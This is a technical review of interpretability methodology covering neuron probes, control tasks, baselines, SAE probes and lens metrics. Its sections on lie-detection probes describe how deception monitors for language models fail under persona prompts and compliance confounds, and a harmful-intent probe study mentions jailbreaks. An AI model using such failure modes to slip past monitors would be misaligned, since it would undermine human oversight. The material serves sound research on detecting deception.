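Even when a sparse probe predicts well on fresh data, other neurons may do equally well. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues retested a claim by Gao and colleagues that a few "H-neurons" detect and help cause false answers. They sampled ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and kept only the questions it answered correctly all ten times or not at all. They fitted an L1 probe on all 348,160 feed-forward neurons. It selected 9 neurons on the trivia set TriviaQA (AUROC 0.811), 8 on the biomedical set BioASQ (0.974) and 4 on the web-search set NQ-Open (0.628).

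Detection therefore replicated, though weakly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues also say that two of their results exceed the originals, but they compare gaps in AUROC with gaps in accuracy, which are different measures. Leaving out questions with mixed answers also probably made the task easier.

The choice of neurons was much less stable. The researchers checked it with a separate TriviaQA run, in which the probe selected 10 neurons instead of 9. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The researchers also refitted the probe on resampled data and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. The average similarity was 0.45 to 0.69. When they replaced the L1 penalty with the squared (L2) penalty, at most a quarter of the selected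 neurons remained among the top-ranked ones.

The L1 penalty explains much of why sparse probes can select different neurons when refitted. If two neurons have identical activations, weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The L2 penalty, which sums the squared weights, is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so an L2 probe splits the weight between the neurons. A replication can therefore reproduce the detection result without finding the same neurons.

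Selection is sometimes more stable. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports Jaccard similarities of 0.67 to 0.76 between the sets selected in different folds, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. Some of that agreement arises because cross-validation folds share much of their training data.

A direct test compares the selected neurons with random ones. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, drew 250 random sets at each set size, from 4 to 256 neurons. Each random set had the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size. On TruthfulQA, the result depended on the model and the set size, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

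### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word's part of speech using activations from ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. If "run" received "adjective", it was an adjective in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

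| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a large hidden layer can memorise nearly any labelling, so its extra 0.1 points are poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech non-linearly. Anyone reproducing the third row first has to settle the size of the hidden layer, which the paper gives as 10 units in one place and 45 in another.

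Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to recover there.

A control accuracy of 71.2% shows how much the probe could memorise, but not how much it relied on memorisation in the real task, so the subtraction doesn't separate real accuracy from memorised accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a control task. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

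Control labels need to be predictable from any shortcut available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Patches from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe can do from position alone. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

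### Other baselines

| Baseline | False conclusion it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Majority class | The probe learned the property, when one label is simply more common |
| Text-only classifier | The model worked out the property, when the words of the text give it away |
| Shuffled labels | The score reflects the data, when it comes from a leak or from selection |
| Untrained model | Training taught the model the property, when an untrained network preserves enough of the input |
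| Random neurons or directions | The selected neurons are special, when most sets of that size would do |

The usual text-only classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a text and give less weight to words that occur in most texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. For sentiment, probes reached 0.97 and beat it by 13 points. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), it came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC on Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. If a probe only ties with this classifier, its score isn't evidence that the model computed the property, although the probe may not be relying on the same words.

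The text-only classifier that a probe is compared with should be as strong as possible and use the same data split as the probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries classifiers based on single words, word pairs, short character sequences and text length, and compares its probes with the best of these. The gap between probe and classifier may also be larger on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier trained on synthetic texts did much worse than the probe on separate evaluation datasets.

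*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares a probe that distinguishes ten emotions with several baselines. The probe scored 63.6% at layer 11, compared with 54.6% for a TF-IDF classifier and 54.5% for a probe on the model's input embeddings. With shuffled training labels, accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Most of the 63.6% is therefore available from the words alone, and the layer adds about nine points.

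Shuffling the labels tests the pipeline only if the shuffle comes before every step that uses the labels. In the example with 10,000 neurons, shuffling first and then repeating the faulty selection would again give an accuracy of about 0.69, and a result that far above chance would expose the error. If the researcher selects neurons with the real labels and shuffles only before the final fit, accuracy can fall to chance and hide the error.

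Hewitt and Liang's untrained model was a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe on it labelled the part of speech correctly for 96.3% of words, almost as many as a probe on ELMo's second layer. Its selectivity was only 20.6, against 31.4 for the second layer, so the probe on the untrained network could rely much more on recognising words. The similar accuracies are therefore weak evidence that the second layer learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context.

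### Truth and deception probes on new data

All these baselines use data similar to the training data, so they cannot show whether a probe has learned the property itself or something that happens to accompany it in that dataset. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But a probe trained on lies told in a setting where the usual expectation of honesty was inverted scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance.

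von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the causes of such failures. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a character from *1984*. Each persona had about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered every question both as a helpful assistant and in the persona. After an automated judge and one of the researchers had checked the answers, 8,916 remained. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an assistant.

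One study tested eight published linear probes, plus a version of one of them adapted to chat. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could identify the false answers from the prompt alone. In the second, both answers followed the persona prompt, so a probe could distinguish them only by the answers themselves.

Three more datasets separated truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, worked examples rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. In another, the prompt described a persona who privately held a false belief. In the third, only the wrong answer followed a formatting instruction. For example, when the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

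The table gives the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe | Trained on | Own prompt | Persona prompt for both | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
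| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters with a motive to deceive or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Cooney DYL | Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
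| Cundy DolusChat | Paired true and false chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| MacDiarmid CP | One question about being helpful | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill SD | One question about being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | Statements and forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Six of the existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 in the first test, but two of these fell below chance when both answers followed the persona prompt. In the compliance test, every existing probe except Goldowsky-Dill SD scored below 0.4. A score near zero shows that a probe is reliably detecting something, probably whether the answer followed the instruction. The failures under a shared persona prompt also appeared on both Gemma models and were often more severe.

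Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe with additional examples in which the system prompt required a wrong answer, so that truth no longer correlated with compliance or likelihood. They note that its perfect scores on the three extra datasets are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to stop the probe from relying on compliance or likelihood. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, because its training data included no personas.

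Compliance and likelihood don't fully explain the probes' scores. Cundy DolusChat and Marks/Bürger Lie failed the compliance test but still scored about 0.9 under the shared persona prompt, where the true answer is also the less compliant one. On Gemma 4, Cooney DYL passed all three extra tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under the shared prompt. The results also depend on the definition of a lie. A probe for intentional deception might reasonably not flag a model that is openly playing a flat-earther, but this study counts that as a failure.

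More varied training data can also help with other kinds of distribution shift. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes on Gemma 3 models scored above 0.96 on clean data but were fragile on text from a different distribution. After training on several writing styles, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from training. A replication should therefore test the probe on at least one dataset that separates the property from the feature most likely to occur with it.

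### Testing whether the model uses the information

Even a probe that works on new data shows only that the information is available. Experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed that a model can carry information that its task doesn't require. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it inside the model and observe the output.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a neuron or a direction. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues set one French neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia to zero, and the model's loss on French text rose by 8% on average. For a French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the rise was 0.2%. The effect was mostly confined to French, which is evidence that the models use these neurons. But removing single neurons that predicted people's gender or occupation had little effect on the model's ability to classify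 those people. This null result does not show that the information goes unused, because other neurons may also carry it or the model may have computed it earlier.

An ablation also needs a random comparison. When Cavus and colleagues suppressed the H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.496 to 0.472. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the H-neurons. Their significance test compared the model with H-neurons suppressed to the unaltered model, not to the one with random neurons suppressed.

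For a probe on the residual stream, the weight vector $w$ may be the wrong direction to remove. Suppose an activation is $(s + n, n)$, where $s$ is the property and $n$ is unrelated noise. The best probe has $w = (1, -1)$, because subtracting the second entry cancels the noise. But the model stores $s$ along $(1, 0)$. Removing the activation's component along $w$ leaves $(n + s/2,\; n + s/2)$, which still depends on $s$. The difference between the two classes' average activations is a better choice here, because it points along $(1, 0)$ if the noise has the same average in both classes. If the researcher standardised the activations before fitting, they also need to divide each weight by that entry's standard deviation to get the probe's direction in the model's own coordinates.

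Changing the property's value is more informative than removing it, because it predicts a specific new output. If $v$ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1, and $c$ is the average of $v \cdot h$ in the other class, the altered activation is

$$h' = h + (c - v \cdot h)\, v$$

For a probe on tense, moving a past-tense activation along the probe's direction to the present-tense average should change the model's continuation from "walked" to "walks" and leave its other predictions mostly intact. A shift of the same size in a random direction should not. If only the probe's direction produces the change, the model's later layers respond to it as predicted. To show that the model needs that direction in ordinary use, the researcher must also remove it and find that the model then gets the tense wrong.

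## Do probes on sparse autoencoder features beat plain probes?

In tests on more than a hundred datasets, plain probes have usually done as well as probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, or better. Researchers train SAEs because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as the "social security" neurons in Pythia did, which limits sparse probes on neurons. An SAE rewrites activations in terms of units that ideally respond to one thing each. In theory, a probe on these units would need fewer examples and pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on the raw activation.

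### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a small network trained separately from the language model, which stays unchanged. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of non-negative numbers $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = D z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature consists of a column of $D$, which is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$, which is the amount of that direction in the activation. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while the function $\sigma$ keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. In a TopK SAE, $\sigma$ keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. In a JumpReLU SAE, $\sigma$ keeps only the entries that exceed a threshold learned for each feature. The width of an SAE is its number of features, and its L0 is the average number of features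 active per token.

Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most, often with another language model writing the description. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses, so researchers cannot check the features against one. They can test the features indirectly by measuring how well a probe trained on them predicts known labels.

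### Why features might help a probe

The expected advantage is largest when training data are poor. With only ten labelled examples, a plain probe can fit almost any labelling perfectly. Suppose instead that each SAE feature is active on a random 1% of texts. The chance that a given feature is active on all five positive examples and none of the five negative ones is then

$$0.01^5 \times 0.99^5 \approx 10^{-10}$$

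Even among a million features, such a match would be unlikely to occur by chance. Real features also respond to topic and format, which makes a chance match less unlikely, but a few suitable features could still give a probe an initial advantage.

The same reasoning applies when one class has very few examples. It also applies when some labels are wrong, because a probe on a handful of features is less able to fit the wrong labels than a probe on thousands of entries. In each case, the benefit depends on whether the SAE has learned features that match the concept.

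### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested these expectations on their 113 yes-or-no tasks, which include recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences and text written by ChatGPT. Their main results use Gemma-2-9B and SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection from Google DeepMind.

To fit an SAE probe, they passed the last token's activation at layer 20 through the encoder. They ranked the features by the difference between their class means in the training data, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. For baselines, they fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and small neural networks to the raw activation. They chose each method's hyperparameters from ten settings.

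If the researchers had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score, the SAE side would have gained from the extra attempts alone. They instead imagined a practitioner who has a set of methods, a "quiver of arrows", and picks one by its score on validation data. If $P$ is the set of baselines and $P'$ is the same set with the SAE probes added, the value of the SAE probes is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{method chosen from } P') - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{method chosen from } P)$$

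Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. A practitioner who chooses by validation score picks the SAE probe, which scores 0.02 lower than the baseline on test data.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 training examples) | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
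| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted test data | Language, wording or difficulty, on 8 tasks | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

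The last two rows compare one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because noisy or unshifted validation data would be a poor guide to the test data.

The researchers used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have put the SAE probes at a disadvantage. But they chose the SAEs and the number of features partly by average test score, which favoured the SAE probes. Adding several SAE probes to the quiver also raises the chance of picking one with a lucky validation score, but the SAE probes still lost when the researchers compared test scores directly. With very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the code broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again brought no average gain in the first four conditions, though they did better on a few individual tasks.

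The result on shifted data is surprising, since a feature that captures a concept should carry over to new wording. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French. It had matched an English phrase, a limit missing from its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors".

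They also tried to remove misleading features. For three tasks, one language model described the top eight features and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the feature ranked most relevant raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and did not help on the third. Both gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. On the French texts, the best of the eight features was the one ranked last, which the first model had described as responding to laboratory equipment.

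### An earlier advantage that did not replicate

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported somewhat better results for SAEs. The Anthropic team trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts, then tested on several other synthetic sets and one set they call "human". They took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a step known as max-pooling.

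On the synthetic sets, max-pooled features did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On the human set, raw activations did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features had their clearest advantage on prompts that were translated into other languages or encoded, where they scored 0.96 and raw activations scored 0.90. Bricken and colleagues presented these results as preliminary and described raw activations as a strong baseline.

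Kantamneni and colleagues had no access to those prompts, so they tested the more general claim on a random subset of their own tasks. They give the size of this subset as 60, but their table of results lists 46 tasks, and the published percentages correspond to whole numbers only out of 46:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% (1 of 46) |
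| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% (9 of 46) |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% (4 of 46) |

They first used their usual setup, in which both probes used only the last token, and the SAE probe almost never won. When they max-pooled the SAE features over the whole text, as Bricken and colleagues had done, the SAE probe won on nearly a fifth of the tasks. This apparent partial replication came from an unequal comparison, because the SAE probe could now use every token while the baseline still had only the last one.

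The final step was to give the baseline a way to use every token too. Max-pooling raw activations works poorly, so they used an attention probe with two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

Here $q$ sets the weight of each token, and $v$ is the probe's direction. Validation scores then decided between the last-token and pooled versions on each side, and the SAE probe's wins fell by more than half. The AUROCs on four of the tasks show how much the choice of baseline matters:

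| Task | Last-token baseline | Max-pooled SAE probe | Attention-pooled baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

The SAE probe beats the last-token baseline on all four. It does clearly worse than the attention-pooled baseline on the first two, matches it on the third, and beats it on the fourth by about half its margin over the last-token baseline.

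The comparison that produced 19.6% changed both the representation and the number of tokens available, so either change could have caused the wins. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem by max-pooling both raw activations and SAE features, but max-pooling suits SAE features better than raw activations. If a raw activation is (3, 0) at one token and (0, 3) at another, max-pooling gives (3, 3), a vector that occurred nowhere in the text. If the entries are SAE features, (3, 3) usefully indicates that both features were active somewhere in the text. A fair comparison therefore uses a suitable pooling method for each representation. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe.

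This failed replication does not show that the original measurements were wrong. The SAE probe still won on four tasks, which the bioweapons prompts may resemble. The SAEs also differed. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on extra biology text, which improved the results on every test set except the human one, while Gemma Scope is a general-purpose collection. The replication did not find a similar small advantage across tasks. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the team behind the 113-dataset study, reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

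### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a negative result on a single, more practical task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. They expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn superficial patterns.

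The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting the words in it. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

Plain linear probes were almost perfect, even on the shifted set. A probe on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat text, so they trained them further on conversations with the model, but this closed only about half the gap.

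To find where the information was lost, they fitted a plain linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. This probe had no limit on its number of features, but it also did much worse on the shifted set than a probe on $x$. The loss therefore came partly from the SAE, which had failed to reproduce something the task needed. In a related result, Bricken and colleagues had found that a probe on the residual $x - \hat{x}$, the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, did about as well as one on the features or the full activation.

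Smith and colleagues note that their comparison was biased against the SAEs in one way. They had used SAE probes to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as closing brackets, and had removed those differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the plain probes might have relied on them and done worse on new prompts. The team still decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, based on several negative results from different groups, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues. They said that their own probing result would not have been enough.

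### Using features to find what nobody labelled

Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and debugging datasets. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) cites a position paper by Peng and colleagues as arguing that SAEs are mainly valuable for discovering concepts, despite their limits in other tasks. Poor probing results do not directly contradict this, because a probe needs someone to choose and label a concept first, while an SAE provides many candidate concepts without labels.

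Bricken and colleagues made such a discovery in their synthetic data, where a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as "use 2000 words", often indicated a harmless prompt. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the plain probe classified almost all of them as harmless. For comparison, they looked for phrases that activated the most heavily weighted individual entries of the raw activation. They found polite endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which caused far fewer misclassifications.

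That baseline was weak because single entries of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues used a stronger one, running the whole plain probe over ordinary text and reading the tokens where it scored highest. They had noticed that an SAE feature for punctuation could separate human from ChatGPT text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The plain probe also scored highest on punctuation, so they could have used it to find the same flaw in the dataset.

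The results were more favourable to SAEs on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature was active on many ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. Plain logistic regression exposed similar labelling errors. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority much more often than the plain probe did. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the feature must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

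A plain probe gives only one direction per labelled question, whereas an SAE can separate several patterns in the same data. But a feature's automatic description can be misleading. One feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989. A replication of a discovery claim should therefore check the feature on new texts and compare it with the tokens that a plain probe finds.

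### Modified SAEs and very large activations

Some work from 2026 examines whether the SAEs themselves cause these results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. If SAEs for language models are similarly incomplete, they will often lack a feature for the concept being probed, even if they reconstruct activations well.

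Noroozi and colleagues changed the input and design of the SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, they used the average Jacobian to keep only the 1,536 of 2,304 directions with the largest average effect on the model's final activations. They also built an SAE that first applies a learned affine map, then uses the same unit-length directions to detect features and to rebuild the activation. On the 36 probing tasks in SAEBench, the new design beat the existing SAEs they compared it with at the same dictionary size. Discarding directions beforehand usually added little. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the gains were marginal, and in one comparison at layer 20 an existing SAE did better.

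Noroozi and colleagues nevertheless write that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections raised by the 113-dataset study, but their experiments don't support this. They tested on the 113 datasets only under standard conditions, not with scarce data, class imbalance or label noise. They also restricted the plain probe to a few entries of the raw activation, as many as the SAE probe had features, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues let it use the whole activation. The results show only that the new features are a better basis for very small probes.

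Delisle and Tan examined how SAEs behave when a single direction holds most of the activation variance. An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. For example, it can produce the vector (10, 0) with one feature along (1, 0), or with two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a value of 6.25. The second entries cancel, and TopK training does not favor the one-feature version as long as both fit within the limit on active features. Removing the first of the two features leaves (5, −3.75), so the second entry is no longer zero. Such a feature therefore looks important when a researcher ablates it, even though another training run may not produce it.

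In five of the ten models tested, about 44 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in an SAE trained from a different random seed, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Reconstruction scores can also hide the problem. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

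Their correction removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred between runs. Probing accuracy hardly changed. The table gives average accuracy over four text classification tasks, with every probe using activations averaged over up to 64 tokens:

| Model | Plain probe (%) | 20 features, standard → corrected (%) | 100 features, standard → corrected (%) |
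|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 75.1 → 74.8 | 79.0 → 79.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.0 | 79.0 → 79.3 | 83.0 → 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 79.4 → 79.3 | 83.3 → 82.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 78.9 → 79.3 | 82.0 → 82.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 79.8 → 80.1 | 83.9 → 83.9 |

The plain probe was ahead in all eight models tested, before and after the correction. Large activations also probably don't explain the main results of Kantamneni and colleagues. In Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, about 92% of the top features already recurred between runs, and the reconstruction scores of the Gemma Scope SAEs showed little of the distortion. But these probes had up to 2,000 training examples per class, so nobody has yet shown whether the correction helps when labels are scarce.

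## Which measurement tests which claim about a lens?

A probe can be scored against labels, but a lens has none, so its score depends on what the researcher thinks a good readout should contain. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the tuned lens was the best of three lenses at predicting the model's output, while the Jacobian lens was the best at showing the steps that led to it. Each was the worst of the three on the other measurement. A replication that uses only one of these measurements could therefore favour either lens, depending on which it uses.

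### Four measurements

Next-token agreement compares the lens output $q_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with the model's final distribution $p$. The usual measure is $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$ averaged over positions, which tuned-lens training minimises. A simpler measure is how often the two distributions have the same top token. Both test whether a layer's readout predicts the model's output.

Testing whether a lens shows an intermediate concept requires prompts whose hidden step the researcher knows in advance. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Let $R_i$ be the best rank that the concept for prompt $i$ reaches at any layer, read at one chosen position. For $N$ concepts,

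$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[R_i \leq k]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the best ranks on four prompts are 1, 4, 30 and 2,000, then pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%.

To get a single number, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and take the area under the curve (AUC), scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If the curve runs from $k = 1$ to $k = K$, the area is

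$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\ln R_i}{\ln K}\right)$$

With $K$ = 1,000, the four ranks contribute 1, 0.80, 0.51 and 0, so the AUC is 0.58. The same ranks give 0.49 with $K$ = 100 and 0.71 with $K$ = 50,000, so a report has to include $K$. This AUC is unrelated to the AUROC used for probes, and a value of 0.5 does not mean chance performance.

Next-token agreement and pass@k leave the model's computation unchanged, so they cannot show that the model uses what the lens displays. An ablation test removes the activation's component along the concept's vector $v$ and measures how much the output changes from $p$ to a new distribution $p'$:

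$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\, v, \qquad \text{effect} = D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$$

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses the same edit with vectors scaled to length 1. A large divergence shows that the output depends on the direction, but not that the direction stands for "spider", because an edit that simply damages the computation also produces a large divergence.

A swap test is more specific because it predicts a new answer. If the matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ holds the vectors of the source and target concepts, the swap exchanges the activation's two coefficients $c$ on them:

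$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. The success rate is the share of prompts on which the model's top token becomes the answer that the target implies. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6.

Unlike ablation, a swap depends on the relative lengths of the two vectors. With vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), swapping turns the activation (3, 1) into (1, 3). If the second vector is instead (0, 2), the result is (0.5, 6), which has twice as large a component in the second vector's direction. Replication reports should therefore state whether the vectors were scaled before the swap.

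### The chance level of pass@k

The any-layer rule gives a lens many attempts at each concept. Suppose a lens returned an independent random ordering of $V$ tokens at each of $L$ layers. The probability that a given concept would reach the top $k$ at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{V}\right)^{L}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this gives:

| $k$ | One layer | Any of 25 layers |
|---|---|---|
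| 10 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 40% |

A pass@10 of 20% would therefore be far above chance, but a pass@1000 of 40% could come from noise. Readouts at neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the chance level for a real lens with no information would usually lie between the two columns. The chance level also rises with the number of layers. At 65 layers, pass@1000 would be 73% by chance, so a comparison between models should use the same number of layers. Searching over positions raises it too, since 20 positions and 25 layers give 500 readouts, enough for even pass@10 to reach about 10% by chance.

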